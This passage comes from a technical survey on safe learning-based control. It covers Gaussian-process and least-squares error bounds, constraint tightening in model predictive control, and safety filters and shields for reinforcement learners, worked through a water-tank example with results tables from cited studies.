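Subtracting the second sum offsets the gain from random fluctuation. Because the noise has mean zero given the past, no betting rule g can raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1. This holds however the controller chooses its inputs, provided it chooses each one before the noise arrives. Averaging the wealth over rules g drawn from a Gaussian process gives exp(N²/2R²)/√det(I + K/λ), whose expected value is also at most 1.

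By Ville's inequality, such non-negative wealth, starting at 1, ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. Solving for N gives the noise term in β. Chowdhury and Gopalan used a more complicated double average. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, prove the thesis version more simply, by applying the known finite-dimensional result to a finite number of basis functions and letting that number grow.

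Because the bound holds simultaneously after every measurement, the controller can keep using the narrowest interval found so far at each level. Later intervals can be wider because β grows with the data. After a million more measurements at x = 0, β would be about 7.3, and the margin 0.46 metres away would rise from 2.5 to 3.2 cm even though σ had fallen slightly.

### The same bound for linear models

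The finite-dimensional result came first, in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011). It covers models of the form f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of d known features and θ is an unknown vector. In the tank, the features might be a constant, for a steady inflow, and the level, for a leak proportional to it. In linear control, the features are the state and the action, so the same argument bounds the matrix errors Δ_A and Δ_B.

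*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) uses a version with noise of scale 1, features of length at most 1 and a limit m on the length of θ. The scaling factor after t measurements is

m + √(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + t/d)).

With d = 2, m = 2 and δ = 0.01, this is 6.7 after 1,000 measurements and 8.0 after a million. If the new data are spread like the old, the standard deviation falls about 32-fold over the same increase in data, so the margin shrinks almost as fast as in ordinary statistics. The bound's inputs are also easier to justify, since an engineer can often put a limit on how large a physical coefficient can be. But the bound is valid only if f is a combination of the listed features, and a leak that starts abruptly at some level would make it invalid.

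### Assuming the function comes from the prior

The bounds so far are frequentist, meaning that the function is fixed and the probability refers to the noise. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) uses a Bayesian approach that does not need B. It assumes that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process with kernel k, and that the noise is Gaussian. Given the data, f(x) at any one level then has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). A 99% pointwise error bound is 2.58σ(x), or 1.15 cm at the level 0.46 metres away.

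A uniform bound can be derived by placing a grid over the inputs with spacing τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most √(2 ln(M/δ)) σ(x) at all M grid points simultaneously. Between grid points, the bound needs an extra term for how much f, μ and σ can change, and this term shrinks with τ. A finer grid reduces the extra term but increases M, which appears in the bound only inside a logarithm.

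If the tank's level ranges over 5 metres and the grid spacing is half a millimetre, then M ≤ 10,001 and the factor is 5.26. At 0.46 metres from the measurement, the margin is 2.34 cm plus about 0.18 cm for the gaps between grid points, or about 2.5 cm. This matches the frequentist margin only by coincidence, since a different B would change the frequentist margin but not this one.

The calculation requires a limit on the slope of f. An engineer may know this limit from physics, and if not, Lederer and colleagues can use the prior to derive one that holds with high probability. They argue that assuming f is drawn from the prior is weaker than assuming a known B, because the RKHS of a smooth kernel is small. For the squared-exponential kernel it contains only analytic functions, whereas draws from the prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function.

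Neither assumption implies the other. A draw from the prior lies outside the RKHS with probability 1, so no finite B exists for it (Scampicchio, Arcari et al., 2025, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*). The probabilities also refer to different things. If a manufacturer built many tanks whose leaks varied as the prior describes, the Bayesian bound would hold for at least 99% of them. It gives no guarantee for a particular tank whose leak is unusual under the prior, whereas the frequentist guarantee applies to every leak with norm up to B.

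### Separating noise from missing data

The determinant form multiplies all of σ by a factor that includes the noise, even far from the data, where noise hardly affects the prediction. In the tank it gives a bound of 5.7 cm four metres from the measurement, although f cannot exceed 2 cm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error caused by noise separately from the rest. The resulting bound is Bσ̃(x), where σ̃ is σ with the noise contribution removed, plus a noise term that depends on how strongly each measurement influences the prediction at x.

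The table applies these formulas to the tank's single measurement, with δ = 0.01 throughout. With one measurement, the split bound is uniform over levels because only one noise value is random. With more measurements, it needs a grid to be uniform, as in the Bayesian approach.

| Margin in cm | At the measured level | 0.46 m away | 4 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2 alone, no data | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
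| Constant β = 2 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Determinant form, λ = 0.01 | 0.57 | 2.54 | 5.72 |
| Determinant form, λ = 1 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 2.31 |
| Bayesian, pointwise | 0.26 | 1.15 | 2.58 |
| Bayesian, uniform | 0.71 | 2.52 | 5.44 |
| Noise and missing data split | 0.34 | 1.16 | 2.00 |

The two determinant rows differ only in λ, which the designer may choose freely before seeing the data. A large λ reduces β but makes the prediction less responsive to the measurement, so it tightens the error bound far from the data and loosens it near them.

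Teutsch and colleagues also tested how the choice of bound affects control. They simulated a system with a known linear part and an unknown function of the state. The next state had to stay above a limit, so the controller subtracted the error bound from the predicted next state before checking it against the limit. With B = 1 and δ = 0.001, they measured the share of 1,000 test states from which some allowed action passed this check. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest share. With up to 1,000 measurements, the split bound gave the highest share except when data were scarce, where an earlier bound by Fiedler and colleagues gave a share less than 1.1% higher.

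The designer's knowledge of the noise matters as much here as it does for a known model. With skewed, heavier-tailed noise, a split bound that used only the noise variance left no allowed action at any test state. A split bound that used the shape of the tails left an allowed action at 71.6% of the test states after 1,000 measurements.

The proof of the split bound assumes that the measured inputs do not depend on earlier noise. Records from a running controller violate this assumption, because the tank's next level depends on the last disturbance. The looser determinant form covers these records, while the tighter split bound suits data from a planned experiment in which an engineer sets the levels in advance.

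Computing time also limits exact Gaussian-process regression, which must factorise a matrix with one row for every measurement. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the kernel with one built from a finite set of trigonometric functions, for use in safe predictive control. Its uniform bound combines the self-normalised noise term with a term for the part of f that those functions cannot represent. The bound still needs a limit B on the RKHS norm.

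## Predictive control with learned model-error bounds

A Gaussian-process error bound limits the model's one-step prediction error from a known state. But a predictive controller plans many steps ahead, and after the first step the state is uncertain. Since the error bound depends on the state, the bound on the next error is uncertain too.

Suppose the tank's records come mostly from around the usual height. The model predicts no leak, and its error bound is 0.01 metres at the usual height and grows by 0.1 metres for every metre away from it. The controller plans to hold the level 0.5 metres above the usual height, and the pump again removes half of any deviation from the plan. The first error is at most 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.06 metres. The level can then be as high as 0.56, where the bound is 0.066, so after two steps the deviation can reach 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.066 = 0.096. The largest possible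 deviation eventually settles at 0.15, compared with 0.12 if the bound had stayed at 0.06.

The margin now depends on the plan. It is 0.075 for a plan that holds the level at 0.2 and 0.22 for one that holds it at 0.78, the highest level the controller can plan for under a limit of 1. The margin can't be computed in advance, so the optimiser has to compute it while comparing plans. The margin may also keep growing along the plan. If the error bound grew by 0.6 per metre instead of 0.1, each step would multiply the deviation by 1.1, and a long plan would have no allowed levels left.

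Scampicchio and colleagues count this propagation of uncertainty among the three main challenges for predictive control with Gaussian processes. The available methods trade off computational speed, conservatism and provable guarantees in different ways.

### Treating the future state as Gaussian

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, approximate the future state by a Gaussian distribution at every step, explicitly giving up strict guarantees for faster computation. Their planning model combines known physics with a Gaussian process that learns only the remaining error. For a car, the Gaussian process corrects the velocities but not the position, because position follows from velocity by geometry. This reduces the number of inputs and therefore the amount of data the model needs.

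The controller carries a mean and a variance along the plan. For the tank with its feedback, the main version of the method gives

next variance = (0.5 + μ′)² × current variance + σ² + noise variance,

where μ′ is the slope of the predicted leak at the planned level and σ² is the Gaussian process's variance there. The slope matters because a level that is higher than planned also has a different leak. A cheaper version omits μ′. If the slope is 0.3, the current variance should be multiplied by 0.64, but the cheaper version multiplies it by 0.25 and understates the uncertainty. If the slope is −0.3, the right factor is 0.04 and the cheaper version overstates it. A third version, called moment matching, computes the mean and variance of each prediction exactly for certain kernels. The true distribution is still not Gaussian, so even this version is an approximation.

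The margin then follows as in stochastic predictive control with known noise, and is 1.645 predicted standard deviations for a 95% chance constraint. If there are several limits, the designer can divide the 5% allowed probability of violation among them. With an even split between two limits, each gets 2.5% and a margin of 1.96 standard deviations. The formula in the paper divides the 95% instead, which would give a negative margin for two limits.

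Hewing and colleagues tested the method on miniature remote-controlled race cars, computing a new plan every 20 milliseconds. They first drove 20 laps with the physics model alone, and the cars had several small collisions with the track boundary. They then trained the Gaussian process on 325 data points from those laps and drove 20 more.

| | Physics model only | With Gaussian process and margin |
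|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans computed within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The second controller drove more consistently and avoided almost all of the persistent problems. Hewing and colleagues attribute this partly to the better model and partly to the margin. They did not test the better model without a margin, so the results can't separate the two effects.

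The margin in this test was also small. The controller narrowed the track by one standard deviation of the predicted position, measured in its most uncertain direction. A two-dimensional Gaussian position falls within one standard deviation of its mean only 39% of the time, but next to a straight boundary the car would stay on the track about 84% of the time if the Gaussian approximation were exact. The controller applied the margin only to the first 20 of the 30 planned steps, to avoid excessive caution.

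### Ellipsoids and a plan for getting back

Koller and colleagues replace the distribution with a set. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, computes an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could reach after one step, uses it to compute another for two steps, and so on. Each ellipsoid has a centre p and a matrix Q that describes its width in each direction. For the tank, the ellipsoid is an interval.

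To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the algorithm approximates the known part of the model by a straight line (in several dimensions, a linear function) around the centre, and passes the ellipsoid through it. It then widens the result by

βσ(centre) + L_g l + ½ L_h l².

The first term is the learned error bound at the centre. In the second, l is the farthest the state and the action responding to it can be from the centre, and L_g bounds how quickly the unknown part of the dynamics can change. The third term covers the curvature of the known model. The algorithm then encloses the result in a new ellipsoid, which adds more slack. A second version uses the slope of the learned prediction and the rate at which σ changes, which can give smaller ellipsoids. The tank calculation with 0.06 and 0.1 is a one-dimensional case of this version.

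For a limit of the form h·x ≤ b, the plan must satisfy h·p + √(hᵀQh) ≤ b at every step, so the square root is the margin. If β is valid, then with probability at least 1 − δ the ellipsoids all contain the true state throughout the whole period of operation, whereas the chance constraints of Hewing and colleagues apply to each step separately. To get this stronger guarantee, Koller and colleagues assume that the system has no random noise and that the controller measures the state exactly.

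SafeMPC also requires the last ellipsoid to lie inside the region where the backup controller is known to work. For example, the controller may raise the tank to 0.9 only if it also has a plan that returns the level to the backup region within the horizon, for every model error the bound allows. The controller applies the first action and then looks for a new plan. If it doesn't find one, it finishes the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The old plan remains safe because its ellipsoids covered all allowed errors. Koller and colleagues therefore prove safety without proving recursive feasibility, which they could not establish without further assumptions.

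The safety plan should be short because uncertainty accumulates, but choosing a good action may require looking further ahead. SafeMPC therefore optimises a safety plan of T steps together with a performance plan of H steps, and forces them to share their first action. The performance plan uses a Gaussian approximation similar to that of Hewing and colleagues. Choosing the best action first and then replacing it with the nearest safe one can fail. In an example from Koller and colleagues, a system at 0 can stay there, move to −1, which is best but forbidden, or move to +1, which is second best. Staying is the safe action nearest to −1, so the system never leaves 0.

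#### The best horizon for exploration

Koller and colleagues used a simulated pendulum, balanced upright with a weak motor, to test how the length of the safety plan affects exploration. At each of 300 iterations, the algorithm picked the state and action with the greatest model uncertainty from which it could still plan a return to the safe region. With a one-step plan, it could go only one step outside that region, and it soon learned little more. Longer plans let it go further, up to a length of four steps. With five steps, the ellipsoid at the end of the plan was so large that few plans were allowed, and the algorithm explored less. The plan lengths ranked the same way when the pendulum moved continuously for 200 steps without resets, though the drop from four steps to five was slight.

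The best horizon depends on how uncertain the model is. Controllers with short horizons gathered more information at first, but those with longer horizons overtook them once the data had reduced the uncertainty. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon as learning levels off.

#### The cart-pole comparison

The main safety test used a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail. The cart started at −2 and had to reach 2.6 without passing the end of the rail at 3 or letting the pole fall. Koller and colleagues ran 8 episodes of 50 steps and repeated this 6 times, for 48 rollouts per setting. They compared SafeMPC, using a 2-step safety plan, to a cautious controller that had the same performance plan with approximate chance constraints but no safety plan. The cost is the squared distance to the goal accumulated over the final episode, averaged over successful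 rollouts only.

| Performance horizon | Cautious control: failures | Cautious control: cost | SafeMPC: failures | SafeMPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The failure rates correspond to 42, 5 and 9 crashes out of 48. SafeMPC never crashed but had a higher cost at every horizon. Its cost was about 7% higher at 15 steps and more than three times as high at 5 steps.

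Koller and colleagues explain the cautious controller's crashes differently at each horizon. With 5 steps, its plans were too short to account for the later consequences of its actions. With 15, the optimiser sometimes found no feasible plan, and the controller had no backup. Neither reason mainly concerns the size of the margin. A cautious controller with a terminal set and a stored backup plan might have done much better, so the test supports SafeMPC as a whole more than it supports the choice of ellipsoids over Gaussian approximations.

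The zero in the table is also not a test of the theorem. Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, a common shortcut that the theorem does not cover. They also derived the backup controller from a linearised version of the true system, which a real learner would not have. Even if all 48 rollouts were independent, a method that crashes 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of no crashes.

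### Sampling whole dynamics functions

Both approaches treat the model errors at different steps as independent, although the unknown function does not change while the system runs. Suppose the tank's leak at the planned level is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step, and the pump does not respond to deviations. Any error in the predicted leak repeats at every step, so after ten steps the standard deviation of the level is 10 centimetres. Treating the ten errors as independent gives √10, or about 3.2 centimetres, which makes the margin too small.

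Worst-case sets have the opposite problem and can overestimate the error. Suppose the pump may be up to 10% stronger or weaker than the model assumes, and the plan raises the level by 0.5 and then lowers it by 0.5. A step-by-step bound allows an error of 0.05 for each action, or 0.10 in total. But the same pump performs both actions, so the two errors cancel and the level returns to where it started.

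*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by sampling complete functions from the Gaussian process. Each sampled function is one possible version of the dynamics and stays fixed over the whole plan. The optimiser searches for a single sequence of actions that respects the limits under every sampled function. The spread of the simulated paths replaces an explicit margin.

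A computer cannot store a random function at every input, so it draws values only where it needs them. To find the tank's next level, it might draw a leak of 2 centimetres at level 0.5. It then adds this value to that function's data, so a second draw at 0.5 will give the same value and a later draw at 0.51 will be close to it. The algorithm discards functions that leave the error band of 2.5 standard deviations around the prediction.

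Prajapat and colleagues compared the three approaches on a simulated pendulum, using the same 31 planned actions for each and 45 training points. As a reference, they simulated 200,000 functions from the Gaussian process. The Gaussian approximation covered much less than the reference range of paths, while the ellipsoids grew exponentially and covered far more. The range spanned by only 20 sampled functions came close to the reference. This comparison measures how well each method propagates the model's uncertainty, but not whether that uncertainty is right, because the reference paths come from the same model.

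In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, a car whose controller used 20 sampled functions avoided the other vehicles. One optimiser iteration took about 32 milliseconds on average, within the 60 milliseconds between control steps, but the demonstration used two iterations per step, which took about 64 milliseconds. With 80 functions, one iteration took 111 milliseconds.

#### How many samples are enough

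A finite number of samples can miss the true function, and the 2024 method has a guarantee only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, calculate how many samples are enough. They fix a tolerance ε and ask for at least one sampled function that is within ε of the true function at every input. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples N satisfies

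N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C + φ(ε))).

The chance that one sample is close enough is at least e^−(C + φ(ε)). The term φ(ε) measures how unlikely a random function from the prior is to stay within ε of zero everywhere. C is an upper bound on the complexity of the difference between the true function and the prediction, which the designer can compute from the data and B, the assumed upper bound on the RKHS norm. With δ = 0.01, a 1% chance per sample requires 528 samples, and a one-in-a-million chance requires about 5.3 million.

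The theorem assumes only that the true function has RKHS norm at most B, not that it is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

As the tolerance ε shrinks, N grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε for a squared-exponential kernel, and exponentially in a power of 1/ε for the rougher Matérn kernels. In both cases, N grows faster when there are more state and action variables.

The controller still needs a margin for the remaining error. Around each sampled path it places balls that cover the tolerance ε and the random noise, which must have a known bound. Each step of the plan multiplies the radius by L, a bound on how much the dynamics can magnify a small difference between two states, and then adds the tolerance and the noise bound. If these add up to 0.01 metres in the tank and the feedback halves deviations at each step, the radius never exceeds 0.02 metres. If L is greater than 1,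 the radius grows exponentially, but from a much smaller starting value than in SafeMPC.

The classical proof of recursive feasibility relies on margins that absorb every prediction error, but some sampled functions may have predicted the last step so badly that the margin does not cover the error. Prajapat and colleagues therefore have the controller recompute every sampled path from the new measurement after each step and discard any function whose path has moved by more than a fixed amount. They choose this amount so that a function within ε of the truth is never discarded. The old plan is still feasible for all the remaining functions, and with probability at least 1 − δ at least one function always remains. The proof also needs a terminal set that works for every sampled function.

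In a simulated lane change, the predicted region became tighter as the number of samples rose from 200 to 20,000 and then 20 million. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues became too large to compute after 14 of the lane change's 51 steps. In a pendulum test with nearly noiseless dynamics, 70 samples were enough for a tolerance of 0.002 and a stated safety probability of 99.9%, and the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. However, one optimiser iteration took about 105 milliseconds, much longer than the simulation's 15-millisecond control step.

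The guarantee in these tests depends on an estimate of the function φ, which has no simple exact formula. Prajapat and colleagues estimated it by sampling functions and counting how many stayed within ε of the prediction. For the pendulum, they also designed the terminal set with only 100 sampled functions. Both steps are reasonable, but the stated 99.9% does not account for the errors they introduce.

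### Linear systems with estimated matrices

Linear models avoid much of this difficulty, because a single number can describe the model error everywhere. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) consider a system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with unknown matrices A and B and a bounded disturbance w. They estimate the matrices by regularised least squares, which fits the data while penalising large entries. After a minimum number of measurements, the estimation error is below a computable radius with probability at least 1 − δ. This radius shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of measurements.

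Earlier methods of this type assumed that the designer had a set known to contain the true matrices, whereas this method builds the set from data. The controller intersects each new set with the previous one, so the set never grows, and a plan that was safe for the old set is also safe for the new one. The classical argument for recursive feasibility therefore holds again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning problem has a solution at every later step and the system stays within all its limits.

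The tube is homothetic, meaning its cross-section keeps the same shape along the plan while the optimiser chooses its size and position at each step. The allowance for model error at each step is proportional to the radius times the size of the planned state and action, so the optimiser can reduce the margin by planning smaller movements. The problem is convex, so standard solvers can reliably find the best plan, whereas optimisers for nonlinear systems may stop at one that is only locally best.

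The controller also adds a small random action at every step. These actions keep the data informative enough for the error bound to hold, but the tube has to be larger to account for them, and they prevent the state from settling completely.

The bound still depends on the size of the true matrices A and B, which a learner may not know. The designer therefore has to supply an upper limit on it, just as a Gaussian-process bound needs a limit on the RKHS norm. The designer also needs one feedback gain that stabilises every system in the initial set. The initial data come from a separate exploration phase, during which the method does not guarantee that the constraints hold. For unstable systems, Lei and colleagues suggest collecting these data in short runs and resetting the system after each one.

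They demonstrate the controller in one simulation of an unstable system with two states. The true path stayed inside the predicted tube, and the states and actions respected all the limits. They do not report the error radius in that simulation, so it is unclear how much data the controller needs to make the proven margin small enough to be useful.

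## Reinforcement learning around a tightened predictive controller

The controllers described so far plan every action themselves and use data only to improve their models. Reinforcement learning improves the policy from rewards, and a planner with tightened constraints can provide the safety that learning alone lacks. The learner can tune the planner's parameters, a neural network can copy the planner's actions, or the planner can check actions that another learner proposes.

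### The planner as the policy

In reinforcement learning, the action value Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A neural network usually estimates it, but Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, use a robust predictive controller instead. Their Q(s, a) is the cost of the best plan that starts with a and satisfies the tightened constraints, and the policy applies the first action of the best plan overall. After each step, the learner compares Q(s, a) with the observed cost plus the value of the next state, and adjusts the planner's parameters to reduce the difference. These parameters can include the weights in the objective, the feedback gain and the disturbance set W from which the planner computes its constraint margins.

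A learner that minimized only cost would shrink W, because a smaller set means smaller margins. Zanon and Gros therefore require W to contain every disturbance observed so far, computed as the actual next state minus the model's prediction. If the tank's observed disturbances lie between −0.08 and 0.06, W can be any interval that covers both values. Only the extremes matter, so the controller stores the corners of the convex hull of the observed disturbances and discards the points inside. But if the learner changes the model's matrices, every past disturbance changes too, and the controller has to recompute them from the raw records.

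With one state, the best W is the observed range. With several states, designers restrict W to a simple shape so that the margins are quick to compute, but this leaves slack in some directions. The learner can move the slack to where it doesn't restrict the task. In a simulation with two states, the cloud's outline had 28 sides and W had four. The target lay on the position limit of 1. Once the plan reached the tightened limit, the learner reshaped W and reduced the position margin by about 0.019. In a second simulation, of an industrial evaporator, learning moved the terminal set closer to the cheapest operating point. Zanon and Gros report no costs or violation counts for either simulation, so the practical gain is unclear.

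Changing the parameters can leave the planner without a feasible plan. Zanon and Gros suggest skipping such an update, taking a smaller step, or constraining the update so that a feasible plan exists. Any of these is enough, because the classical proof of recursive feasibility then applies to the updated controller. To explore, the controller solves the same tightened problem with an extra term that pulls the first action towards a random value. This restriction on exploration can bias policy gradient methods, which directly estimate how the cost changes with the policy's parameters. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) studies these methods for nonlinear planners.

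The guarantee depends on W containing future disturbances as well as past ones. Zanon and Gros point out that no finite set of observations can ensure this for a bounded W without further assumptions. If W for the tank were exactly the observed range and disturbances were independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next disturbance would fall outside W with probability 2/(n + 1) after n observations, or about 0.2% after 1,000.

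When a disturbance falls outside W, the controller enlarges W immediately. If the tank's largest disturbance so far was 0.08 and a new one reaches 0.10, the margin rises from 0.16 to 0.20, and there may no longer be a feasible plan from the current level. The controller then permits violations of the tightened limits at a high penalty, so the system can be unsafe until it recovers. The safety theorem gives a probability of at least η that no violation ever occurs, where η is the probability that W covers every possible disturbance. Zanon and Gros define η but do not compute it.

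*Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses data to estimate which parameter values keep the controller within its limits, and restricts the learner to those values.

### A neural network that copies the planner

A planner can be too slow for the system it controls. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, simulated a chemical reactor in steps of 0.1 seconds, but their planner needed 0.71 seconds on average to choose an action. A neural network trained to copy the planner took 3 milliseconds. The paper treats the copying error as a bounded disturbance.

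Suppose a network runs the tank's pump and its action is always within 0.05 of the planner's. The total disturbance can then reach 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Since the feedback halves errors at each step, the margin on the level rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and planned levels must stay at or below 0.7. Corrections can now use up to 0.15 of the pump's range and the network's error up to another 0.05, so planned actions must stay within 0.8 instead of 0.9. The designer must choose the tolerated error before training, because the network has to copy a planner that already has the larger margins.

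Small errors can require large margins when the system corrects them slowly. For the reactor, Hertneck and colleagues tolerated an error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2, with no other disturbance. Their bound on the deviation shrinks by only about 0.4% per step, and the plan covers 180 steps. By their formula, the state limits are about 27% tighter at the end of the plan. An earlier method of computing the margins would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training procedure could achieve.

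#### Checking the error statistically

Training doesn't guarantee that the error is below the tolerance everywhere, so Hertneck and colleagues test the finished network. They draw random starting states and let the network control the simulated reactor until it reaches the terminal set. A run passes only if the network stays within the tolerance of the planner's action at every state along the way. The states within a run depend on each other, but the runs are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the share that pass. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share is at least the observed share minus

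√(ln(2/δ) / 2p),

where p is the number of runs. They ran 34,980 tests, of which 99.87% passed. With δ = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.87 percentage points, which leaves the 99% they wanted. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

The procedure adds runs and repeats the check until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence only for a single check with a fixed number of runs, and repeated checks give a bad network more chances to pass. The conclusion still holds here, because a network that failed from 1% of starting states would have failed about 350 tests, and this one failed about 45.

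The guarantee covers 99% of starting states drawn from the test distribution. Because the simulated reactor has no random noise, a starting state that leads to a violation does so every time. A run can fail the test without a violation, because it also fails if the network exceeds the tolerance where doing so is harmless.

### Filtering a learner's actions

Another option is to correct the network's actions while it runs. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) does this for a network that copies a planner. A safety filter applies the same idea to a learned policy with no connection to a planner. It replaces any action that cannot be shown to be safe and leaves the rest unchanged.

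*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) built such a filter from a robust predictive controller for linear systems, and *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extended it to nonlinear ones. At each step, the learner proposes an action, and the filter searches for plans that stay within tightened limits and end in a terminal set where a backup controller is known to work. It picks the plan whose first action is closest to the proposal and applies that action. For example, if the tank's level is 0.7, the growing margin limits the next planned level to 0.9. The filter then leaves a proposed rise of 0.1 unchanged but reduces a proposed rise of 0.4 to 0.2.

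If the filter finds no plan, it falls back much as SafeMPC does, but it replans over the remaining steps of the last successful plan instead of finishing that plan. The filter also limits how uncertain the model can be at each planned step, which keeps backup plans away from regions with little data. The aim is to keep the system within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability.

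The filter needs no information about the task, so it can work with any learning algorithm or even a human driver. But always taking the safe action nearest to the proposed one can leave a system stuck, as in the example from Koller and colleagues. A learner that trains with the filter in place can escape, because it learns that a different proposal brings more reward.

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) notes that filtering can worsen a learner's performance, and calls this unavoidable when safety restricts the available actions. Its filter remains feasible under unbounded noise because it plans from a simulated nominal state.

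The guarantees also depend on the model's accuracy. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even small deviations from the assumed model can make a filter fail. They add a second planning problem with relaxed constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies the approach to neural-network models.

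### A shield that switches to the backup controller

Before each step, the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) predicts what would happen if the learner's action were followed by N steps of the backup controller, so it doesn't need to search for a plan. The predictions come from a Gaussian process learned from the system's own data, and moment matching approximates each predicted state with a Gaussian distribution. The shield allows the action if every predicted state stays within the limits with a margin of several standard deviations and the last one lies inside a set that the system never leaves under the backup controller. Otherwise the backup controller acts. For a tolerance of 0.01% per step, the margin is about 3.7 standard deviations. Checking the same tolerance by simulation, with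 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 sampled runs per action.

They tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. For four of the tasks, the table compares it with DMPS, a shield that has access to the exact dynamics and ran without noise, and with CPO, a learner that keeps its average cost within a budget. Each cell gives the average return at the end of training, then the estimated probability of staying safe.

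| Task | Recovery-based shield | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) |

The recovery-based shield had a perfect safety score on all ten tasks at the end of training, but violations occurred earlier, before the Gaussian processes had become accurate. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, and it came entirely from the backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its safe set, both of which the designer must supply.

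The theorem behind the shield assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated and that the predicted states are close to Gaussian. On the obstacle tasks, the predictions failed a statistical test of Gaussian shape at many of the later steps, although the measured skewness was small. Each test used 5,000 samples, too few to reveal much about events with a probability of 0.01%. The check also applies the tolerance to each predicted step separately, but the theorem requires it to cover the whole recovery. With 100 predicted steps at 0.01% each, the chance of a violation at some step could be as high as 1%. The stated lower bounds on safety, such as 90% per episode for the hopping robot, therefore don't follow from the check alone.

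### Limiting the number of unsafe episodes

If some failures are acceptable, a bound on their number may be enough. *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) gives such a bound for cautious Bayesian MPC. The learner begins with a probability distribution over the system's unknown parameters. At the start of each episode, it draws one set of parameters from this distribution and plans as if they were correct for the whole episode. It then updates the distribution with the new data. While the parameters are uncertain, the draws vary widely and the controller explores. As data accumulate, the draws converge on the true values.

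The planner uses tightened limits but can exceed them at a penalty. The designer chooses the margin directly, rather than deriving it from an error bound, to ensure that every unsafe episode incurs a large penalty. Suppose the tank's limit is 1 m, the tightened limit is 0.9 m, and an episode has 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1. Unsafe behaviour can then gain at most 20 in total reward over safe behaviour. With a penalty of 250 per metre above 0.9 m, exceeding the real limit incurs a penalty of at least 25, so an unsafe episode scores at least 5 below one that stays within the tightened limit. Without a margin, a level just above the limit would incur almost no penalty, and the unsafe episode could not be identified from its total reward.

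Regret is the total shortfall compared with the same planner using the true parameters. If regret is 200 over all episodes, at most 40 of them can have been unsafe. For linear systems with suitable rewards, the regret bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes allow about twice as many unsafe ones. The bound requires the planner with the true parameters to stay within the tightened limits on average. An episode counts as unsafe only if it breaks the limit in expectation, so random noise can still cause violations in episodes that count as safe.

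Wabersich and Zeilinger compared the method with a planner that always uses the average of the parameter distribution. In a simulated network of 100 cooling units, both respected the limits throughout, and the method's random draws reduced regret by almost 50%. In a simulated drone search with unknown winds, the method violated the limits more than the simpler planner in the early episodes because it explored more, but its later episodes were safe.

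## Margins set from measured prediction errors

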